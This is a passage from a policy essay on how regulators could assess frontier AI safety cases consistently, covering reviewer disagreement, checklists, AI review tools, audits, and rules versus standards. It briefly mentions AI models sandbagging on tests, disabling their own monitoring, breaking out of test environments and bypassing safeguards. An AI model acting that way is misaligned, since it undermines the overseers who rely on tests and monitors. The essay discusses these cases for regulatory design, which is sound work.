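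Having assessors score the same cases reveals differences in strictness that ordinary training may not correct. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked six law students, law graduates and lawyers to judge whether 120 invented extracts from technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act. Each extract received scores from 1 to 5 from three of the six. All six had attended a training session on the act, yet one scored about 0.9 points too low on average and another about 0.6 points too high. Their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two assessors, and 0.79 without those two people.

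Once a regulator knows that a reviewer is unusually strict, it can show her the figures and discuss the cases where she differed most, but it should not assume that she is wrong. On one extract about credit scoring, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5, and the person who gave it a 1 may have spotted a violation that the other two missed. Practising on decided cases also makes reviewers more consistent without ensuring that they are right, because they learn to reproduce the earlier verdicts, including any mistaken ones.

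### What checklists change

Engineers often use checklists when they review safety cases. An accidental experiment in Seattle and King County gives some reason to doubt the surgeon Atul Gawande's popular argument that checklists improve almost every kind of complicated decision. In 2005 the county revised its health code and gave restaurant inspectors a checklist for about half of the possible violations. They still had to remember the rest, as they had previously done for all of them.

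Ho, Sherman and Wyman studied the change in *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* (2018), which they summarise in a research brief for the Cato Institute. They chose 15 violations whose wording stayed the same, some on the checklist and some not. Using 95,087 inspections, they compared how often the same 37 inspectors cited these violations at the same establishments before and after 2005. Any general change in hygiene or enforcement should have affected both groups, so a difference in how their citation rates changed would point to the checklist.

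The checklist had no appreciable effect, and the sample was large enough to rule out even a moderate one. But making a violation more prominent had a pronounced effect, even when the violation itself was the same. Ho and colleagues suggest that checklists seem to work elsewhere because organisations that introduce them also simplify people's tasks and concentrate on the greatest risks. Hospitals, for instance, often introduce a checklist along with new training and teamwork.

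This study measured how often inspectors cited violations, but did not directly measure whether they agreed with each other. The inspectors had worked under the old code for years and probably knew the items well, so a reviewer who rarely sees a safety case might gain more from a checklist that reminds them to ask whether the model could have held back on its tests. The checklist would ensure that two reviewers both asked the question, but they could still answer it differently. A short list of the most dangerous omissions seems worth having because it takes almost no effort, but a list of several hundred items would recreate the problems of the American nursing-home inspectors.

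### AI tools as reviewers

AI tools can read every page of a safety case and apply the same instructions to each developer. Researchers have started to measure how well the tools do this, and the results so far are mixed.

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, four AI models wrote 960 reviews of four assurance cases, including those for a drug-infusion pump and part of a self-driving car, and scored the cases from 1 to 5. Their scores agreed about as often as chance would predict, with kappas between −0.16 and 0.15. The kappas may be low partly because the range of scores was narrow, since every model's average was between 2.5 and 3.75.

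The models were best at finding structural errors. In one review, GPT-4.1 found every duplicated label in the infusion-pump case. One of those duplicates led Gemini 2.0 Flash to report wrongly that a claim had no evidence. The models also flagged documents as missing when nobody had given them those documents. Yu and colleagues had no expert verdicts on the four cases, so they could not tell how often a model would have agreed with an expert. They conclude that people still have to refine the reviews.

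*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) used human ratings from an earlier study for comparison. In that study, GPT-4 wrote 172 defeaters for the safety cases of a car's cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. Two people rated how well each defeater explained what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Their kappas ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, which is poor agreement for a scale with only three grades.

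Rohlinger and colleagues trained a simple program mainly on defeaters that both people had rated the same way, and tested it on 92 others, most of which the two had disagreed about. On those 92, its kappas with each person ranged from −0.09 to 0.40, compared with −0.50 to 0.33 between the two people. The researchers see this as evidence that automation reduces subjectivity, but agreement between the two people was bound to be low on items selected for disagreement. The program also gave the top grade to 86 of the 92 explanations of why the flaw mattered, which makes its grading very consistent but of little use.

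Marino and colleagues report the most encouraging figures. They had ten AI models score the same 120 extracts as their legal experts. Agreement with the median expert score, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more heavily, ranged from 0.62 to 0.86. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the median on 113 extracts. Some models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini, for example, scored 54 percent of the extracts higher than the median expert did and only 2 percent lower. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh made it less lenient but reduced its overall agreement with the experts.

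These results probably overstate how well the same models would review a real safety case. An AI model wrote the extracts and was told which violations to include, and planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones. Each extract also concerned a single article of the law, and the systems described were for tasks like hiring and credit scoring. A search found no study that compares AI and expert verdicts on a complete safety case for a frontier model.

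All the models in these studies are more than a year old, and current ones would very likely find more errors. But better models would not remove every disagreement, because no AI reviewer can closely agree with two experts who disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

For now, a regulator could have an AI tool search each case for gaps and give all its human reviewers the same list, after they have written down their own doubts. The tool should not be the only reviewer, because its blind spots would then affect every verdict. A developer with access to the same tool could also revise its case until the tool found no more gaps, even if the model was no safer. And if the tool runs on a frontier model, that model's developer may be the company under review or a competitor.

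Clymer and colleagues expect that AI systems may eventually become too complex for people to judge, and that regulators will have to defer to AI advisers. Before regulators could do so, somebody would have to show that an adviser is honest and at least as reliable as human experts. People would still have to review this evidence, because it is itself a safety argument.

### Written reasons and a public record

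Written reasons help the next reviewer treat a similar case the same way, or explain why it differs, but only if the regulator records which facts the decision depended on. A regulator that accepts a case and writes only that the developer's monitoring was "adequate" tells the next reviewer very little. If it instead writes that monitoring was enough because every user went through the developer's own servers, she can see that the decision does not cover a model whose weights anyone can download. Recording such facts could have prevented a dispute like the one over Hitachi's fuel pool, where inspectors used a limit from a different kind of reactor.

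Writing down the reasons for a decision takes time, but it also makes the decision easier to challenge, which gives reviewers a motive to check those reasons. A regulator that follows its earlier decisions too closely will repeat its mistakes, so it needs a way to announce that it will judge future cases differently.

Publishing the reasons for each verdict would let developers predict verdicts and let outsiders compare them, but parts of a safety case have to stay secret. A detailed account of a weapons test could help someone build the weapon, and full publication would show competitors how a company trains its models. Barrett and colleagues accept this and suggest that a developer who withholds evidence should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

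| What a regulator could usually publish | What it might have to withhold |
|---|---|
| The claim, the definition of severe harm and the required confidence | The exact tasks in tests for dangerous abilities |
| The type of argument and the role of each main piece of evidence | Results that show an attacker where the model is most useful |
| Which doubts remained and why the regulator accepted them | How the monitoring works and how someone might evade it |
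| How many reviewers disagreed before they conferred, and about which step | Details of the security around the weights |

Even a redacted record could reveal inconsistent standards. Readers would notice if the regulator required 99 percent confidence from one developer and 99.9 percent from another for the same kind of harm, or if it accepted one case despite an unresolved doubt about sandbagging and rejected another because of the same doubt. But they could not tell whether the redacted evidence justified the difference. Removing the companies' names would do little to hide their identities, since readers could often guess which of a handful of developers had released a model that month.

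### Appeal and audit

Appeals can correct individual verdicts without making officials much more consistent. In Ho's account, two out of three decisions by American disability benefits judges are reversed on appeal. Yet in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013, one of these judges approved 15 percent of claims and another more than 90 percent. An appeal changes the result of one claim, but the judge may go on deciding as before unless somebody draws a general lesson from the reversals.

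An appeal on the substance of a safety case would need a second group of qualified people, who are scarce, and could delay a release by months. Developers would appeal only against verdicts that were too strict. A regulator could let the people who wrote a risk case appeal against a pass. This would give someone a reason to challenge lenient verdicts, but it would also give a competitor's allies a way to delay a rival's model.

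An audit can check both lenient and strict verdicts. In the simplest kind, a second team reviews a sample of decided cases without knowing the first verdict. Auditors with permission to see the secret evidence could also look into differences that readers noticed in the public record. If a regulator decides ten cases a year and each review takes four person-months, auditing two of them adds eight person-months, or a fifth more work. At that rate, comparing 50 pairs of verdicts would take 25 years, so audits of real cases would mainly find individual mistakes, and practice cases would be a faster way to measure agreement.

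Someone also has to make sure the checks continue. Ho cites a 2015 audit of New York City's restaurant inspections, which found that supervisors did not consistently carry out the required field inspections. An outside auditor, like the one that compared America's nuclear regions, is less likely to let the checks lapse when the regulator is busy.

Regulators with many cases can also correct statistically for how strict each inspector is. King County bases a restaurant's rating on its last four routine inspections, and *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* describes how the county adjusts scores within each inspector's area, so that a restaurant with a harsh inspector is compared mainly with others that had the same inspector. However, a mediocre restaurant looks good if its neighbours are worse, and Ho and Elias report that elected officials found the method contentious. It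 would hardly work for frontier AI, where a reviewer might see only one or two developers a year, too few to separate the reviewer's strictness from the quality of the developers' cases.

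## Which requirements to write as rules, and when

A regulator that wrote more of its requirements as rules would need fewer second reviews, practice cases and audits, all of which take experts' time. But writing good rules takes experts' time too.

### When a rule pays for itself

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* argues that a rule usually costs more to write than a broad standard, because lawmakers have to settle its content in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because every company that wants to comply and every official who checks has to work out what it means for the case at hand. That cost recurs with each case, while lawmakers write a rule only once, so rules make most sense for situations that come up often.

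Kaplow uses the disposal of hazardous chemicals as an example. Dry cleaners all handle much the same chemicals, so a government can study the problem once and write a rule for all of them. If only a few companies use a chemical, each in a different way, the government would waste effort writing rules for situations that may never arise.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether developers have tested their models well enough for dangerous abilities. It could spend 40 person-months writing a detailed testing rule, then half a person-month checking each model against it. Or it could spend 10 person-months writing guidance on safety cases, then 4 person-months reviewing each case. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming safety case took roughly 4 person-months, and the other figures are invented.

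| Models assessed before the rule goes out of date | Total cost with a rule (person-months) | Total cost with safety cases (person-months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5 | 14 |
| 5 | 42.5 | 30 |
| 8 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | 44.5 | 46 |
| 20 | 50 | 90 |

The rule takes 30 more person-months to write and saves 3.5 on each model, so it saves work overall only if it stays valid for at least nine reviews (30 / 3.5 ≈ 8.6). There are few frontier developers, but they release models often. Five developers that each released two models a year would reach nine reviews within the first year. But if a new training method made the rule useless after six months, the regulator would have used 42.5 person-months instead of 30.

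The nine models must also be similar enough for one rule to fit them. If half the developers published their models' weights and needed a different test, the regulator would need to write two rules, and each would be worth writing only if it covered nine reviews of its own.

A rule that goes out of date quickly can still be worthwhile if revising it takes little work. Over 20 reviews, a rule that needed revising after every five would take less work than safety cases, as long as each revision took less than about 13 person-months and the safety-case guidance needed no revision.

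Kaplow also counts what companies spend. If a developer needed six more person-months to prepare a safety case than to document that it had followed the rule, the rule would take less work overall from the fourth model onwards. But none of these totals includes the harm from wrong verdicts, so a regulator could pass nine dangerous models with a badly designed test and still have a low total.

### Principles first, rules later

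In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, their term for broad standards, such as a law requiring developers to keep risks at an acceptable level. Regulators and independent evaluators would closely oversee how developers did this. They would need access to information, possibly including a safety case before each release, and powers to correct inadequate practices. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build their regulators' expertise, so that officials could eventually judge a safety case without outside help. As best practices emerged, regulators would turn more requirements into rules.

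American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. The regulators began with specific requirements for power plants. From the 1990s they shifted towards principles, after the requirements had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out an important difference from frontier AI. The US military had developed nuclear technology, so the regulators initially knew more about it than the industry did.

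In their view, a requirement can be more specific if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it, if legal certainty matters a lot, or if companies' interests differ sharply from the public's. By these criteria, they think rules about what developers report to governments can already be quite specific, while requirements for safety frameworks and model testing should stay abstract for now.

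The overall recommendation depends on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | How it supports starting with principles |
|---|---|
| Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly | Requirements have to adapt, and officials need discretion |
| Many safety practices are new | Nobody knows which practices to prescribe |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Principles give them a reason to look for better ones |
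| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Somebody has to oversee them closely |
| Regulators have limited expertise and access to information | Developers should have to find adequate practices |
| Regulators are better at judging practices than at writing detailed rules | Review is more feasible than rulemaking |
| Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | They can afford less predictable requirements |

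The fourth assumption supports oversight more clearly than it supports principles. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that companies with the wrong incentives might interpret a principle to suit themselves, but might equally exploit gaps in a rule.

### The assumptions at the end of 2026

Risks are still changing quickly, but people now understand some of them better. Singer and colleagues report that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These risks were hypothetical not long ago. A regulator can write a more useful rule about an event that has happened than about one that experts have only imagined.

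However, new risks can also appear where existing rules do not apply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. If a regulator had written a detailed rule in 2024 requiring tests just before release, developers could have fully complied without testing for anything that might go wrong during training.

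Many safety practices are also still new. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are recent and have poorly understood limits. Some of the most useful ones could also work less well as AI develops. A rule that prescribed one of these techniques might therefore become less effective even if every developer followed it.

But "nascent" no longer describes every practice equally well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts problems by whether experts lack a scientific or technical consensus, frontier AI fits badly with established risk management, or companies fail to implement what experts already agree on. Problems of implementation are the best candidates for rules, because the regulator would not have to guess what to require. A rule about something experts still dispute would make assessors more consistent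 by picking a side for them.

Regulators' expertise has grown faster than their access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the AI Security Institute with attracting top technical staff and finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Ten other countries have set up similar organisations. Yet in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished reviewing them, and access resumed only after 17 days. This supports the assumption that regulators have limited access, but it weakens the case for relying on review, since nobody can review a model properly without enough information about it.

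The sixth assumption, that judging practices is easier than prescribing them, is only partly convincing. A reviewer can notice that a test is too narrow without knowing how to design a perfect one. Accepting a safety case is harder, because the reviewer has to decide that no important test is missing, which takes much of the knowledge needed to write the rule. Regulators may therefore be ready to reject weak safety cases before they are ready to approve good ones.

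Developers still know their own models best, but outsiders also produce useful methods. Several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free software for testing models. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if others could innovate about as well as developers, if adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could describe them, or if legal certainty became a key goal. In 2024 they thought these conditions did not yet hold overall. By the end of 2026, outsiders seem somewhat closer to matching developers on testing tools, but there is little sign of this for the safeguards inside a model.

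### When Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases

Buhl and colleagues list six conditions that favour safety cases over precise rules. Three overlap with Schuett and colleagues' assumptions: rules are hard to specify, developers know much more than regulators, and developers can absorb the costs. The other three are that rules are hard to change once adopted, the activity is very risky, and the requirement covers few developers.

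How hard rules are to change depends on who writes them. New York rewrote its RAISE Act before it took effect, so even legislation can change quickly when politicians want it to. Technical standards are often slow to change. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford comparison of companies' frameworks with international standards, the standards are often abstract, were not designed for frontier AI, and do not keep up with its development.

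In 2024 Buhl and colleagues considered it only "possible" that frontier AI was a high-risk activity, because experts disagreed. Incidents since then make this condition more likely to hold. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee mentions AI agents that broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents make an expensive review easier to justify, although none was a catastrophe.

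The condition about few developers still holds, but it is less decisive than it looks because, in Kaplow's argument, the number of similar decisions matters more than the number of companies. A regulator can review each safety case thoroughly when there are only a handful of developers, but a developer that updates its model every two months creates as much work for reviewers as six that each release one model a year.

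### Ways to combine rules and safety cases

A regulator can set fixed minimum rules and ask for a safety case about everything else. For example, it could require every developer to test for a list of known dangers, then ask the developer to argue that these tests were enough for its particular model. An official could return a case that lacked a required test before expert reviewers spent any time on it. However, developers may treat the minimum as the target, and a reviewer may feel awkward about failing a company that has obeyed every rule. The law would have to state clearly that meeting the minimum does not show that a model is safe.

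Under a safe harbour, the regulator names a practice and promises to treat developers that follow it as compliant, but lets others argue that a different practice is just as good. EU law has a version called the "presumption of conformity", under which companies that follow certain technical standards are presumed to comply with the law behind them. A small developer could follow the named practice for predictability, while one with an unusual model could submit a safety case.

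A badly chosen safe harbour would protect developers whose models are dangerous. The regulator could limit this by withdrawing the protection from any developer that knew of a danger the practice did not address, though officials would then have to judge what the developer knew. The regulator should also decide which standards qualify, because Schuett and colleagues warn that industry may dominate the bodies that write them.

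This could soon become a practical question in the United States. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies that sets out a path towards a self-regulation standard. If a government later offered a safe harbour to every company that met such a standard, the leading companies would have helped write the standard used to judge their own compliance.

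Rules can also expire. If a testing rule ended after 18 months unless the regulator renewed it, an outdated test could not stay in force just because nobody had time to repeal it. Once it expired, developers would have to submit safety cases until the regulator wrote a new rule. In the example with ten releases a year, a rule would need to last about 11 months to be worth writing, so a six-month expiry date would make little sense. Developers would also need several months' notice of whether the regulator planned to renew the rule, so they could predict how it would assess the model they were training.

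### Incident reports, model weights and catastrophic risk

The right mixture depends on which parts of a requirement a regulator already knows how to specify.

| Requirement | What to fix in rules | What to leave to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | The deadline, the contents of a report, and a list of events that always count | Whether an event that is not on the list is serious enough to report |
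| Security of model weights | Minimum controls on who can reach, move and copy the weights | Whether the controls would stop the attackers this model is likely to attract |
| Acceptability of catastrophic risk | The definition of severe harm, the required confidence, and a duty to submit a safety case | Whether the evidence shows that the model meets the criterion |

Incident reporting is the requirement best suited to rules. Schuett and colleagues think that the information governments need is fairly clear, and that companies may withhold it to protect their intellectual property. A regulator could list events that developers must always report, such as any case outside a test where a model disables its own monitoring. This would avoid most arguments about whether an event was serious enough to report, like the one over the deleted activity log.

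Such a list would require some unnecessary reports, but these do little harm. If developers sent 200 short reports a year and an official spent half a day on each, reviewing them would take about five person-months, only slightly more than one safety-case review. Officials would still have to decide which reports to investigate first. Singer and colleagues list this among the choices California has yet to make.

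The security of model weights needs a more even mixture of rules and judgement. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, says that conventional measures such as physical security and written security policies are just as important for frontier AI as for other software, but that developers also need measures for risks particular to AI. A regulator could turn many of the conventional measures into rules now. For example, it could require two people to approve every copy made of the weights, which an assessor could check in the access log.

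A fixed list of controls can't establish that security is good enough, because that depends on who wants to steal the model. Requiring two people's approval might stop a dishonest employee but not a foreign intelligence agency that has broken into both approvers' computers. Schuett and colleagues suggest drawing on national security experts, who know about such attackers and have already helped make fairly detailed guidance possible. The developer could use a safety case to explain why its controls would work against the most capable attackers it expects.

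Rules against theft also make less sense for a developer that plans to publish its weights. It would need to protect them until it had finished its safety tests. After that, the main question would be whether to publish them at all. The House of Commons committee treats this as a separate gap and wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

The requirement that catastrophic risk be acceptable is the hardest to write as a rule, because a law can set a threshold but assessors cannot measure the chance of a catastrophe the way they can measure a car's speed. Schuett and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about which safeguards are adequate for which dangerous abilities, so a regulator that prescribed one set of safeguards for all models would probably be wrong about some of them.

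A regulator could still add a few absolute limits. Schuett and colleagues mention banning models with particular capabilities, or capping training compute, as examples of a more rule-based approach. Like the compute thresholds in current laws, a compute cap would cover some safe models and miss some dangerous ones. It makes more sense as a temporary measure for a government that thinks nobody can yet assess the largest models than as a permanent definition of acceptable risk.

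### Arguments for and against more rules now

Kaplow's argument supports rules wherever many companies need to know the same thing. A company is more likely to comply if it can find out cheaply what the law requires. Under a broad standard, it may guess wrongly or not bother to find out. This matters most for developers with small legal departments, though even excellent lawyers cannot tell a company how an assessor will judge a new kind of evidence.

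Rules also suit weak regulators, because Buhl and colleagues consider that they take fewer resources to check than safety cases. An agency with ten employees could check every developer's reporting dates but might manage only a few thorough reviews a year. A regulator also needs some rules before it can exercise judgement, as the AI Security Institute's 17 days without access show. A law could require developers to give the regulator access to each new model a fixed number of days before release, although an American developer might then face conflicting demands from the British and American governments.

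The risk of industry capture is a less clear reason to choose one approach over the other, since Buhl and colleagues see openings for it in both subjective reviews and rulemaking. A company that captures one reviewer may get one weak case approved, but it can use a loophole in a rule for every model until somebody closes it. The risk is therefore a better argument for making both processes public than for choosing either one.

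Schuett and colleagues make the main case against prescribing particular practices too soon. They doubt that doing so now would reduce risks to an acceptable level without also preventing beneficial uses. Developers would also have less reason to innovate, and might game the rules, as Volkswagen did with software that made its diesel cars run more cleanly during emissions tests. A developer could similarly train a model to do badly on a prescribed test of dangerous knowledge while leaving most of that knowledge intact.

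Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments, which may entrench ineffective policies if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The risk of entrenchment is a stronger argument against detailed rules on safeguards than against rules on reporting and access. A reporting rule that requires slightly too much information creates some extra paperwork, whereas a rule that prescribes the wrong safeguard can do harm for as long as it lasts.

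### Britain's plan for best practice

The AI Security Institute's October plan is meant to produce the knowledge that future rules would need. It followed a speech on 22 September in which the Prime Minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The Institute intends to work with developers and others on the technical practices it considers most urgent, and to establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It stresses that it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

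This resembles the later part of Schuett and colleagues' sequence, in which best practices gradually become more specific requirements. But Britain has skipped the binding principles and close oversight that come first, so a developer that ignored the new best practice would not be breaking any AI safety law. Because the approach is voluntary, developers may still share methods that they would hide from a regulator looking for violations.

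Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a more commercial way to encourage common methods. They want Inspect to become the standard testing tool for governments, companies and evaluators, and the AI Security Institute to help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation body could then certify firms that met those requirements, and government buyers could insist on a certified firm even before Parliament passed a law. Using the same software would also make it less likely that two firms got different scores just because they ran the test differently.

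A regulator could use its experience of reviewing safety cases to decide when a practice is ready to become a rule. Suppose reviewers have accepted the same method of testing for hidden abilities in nine consecutive safety cases, and no later incident has exposed a flaw in it. The regulator could then make the method a safe harbour, and turn it into a minimum requirement once developers with different kinds of model had used it successfully. If reviewers still disagreed about the method after nine cases, making it a rule would hide their disagreement without resolving it.
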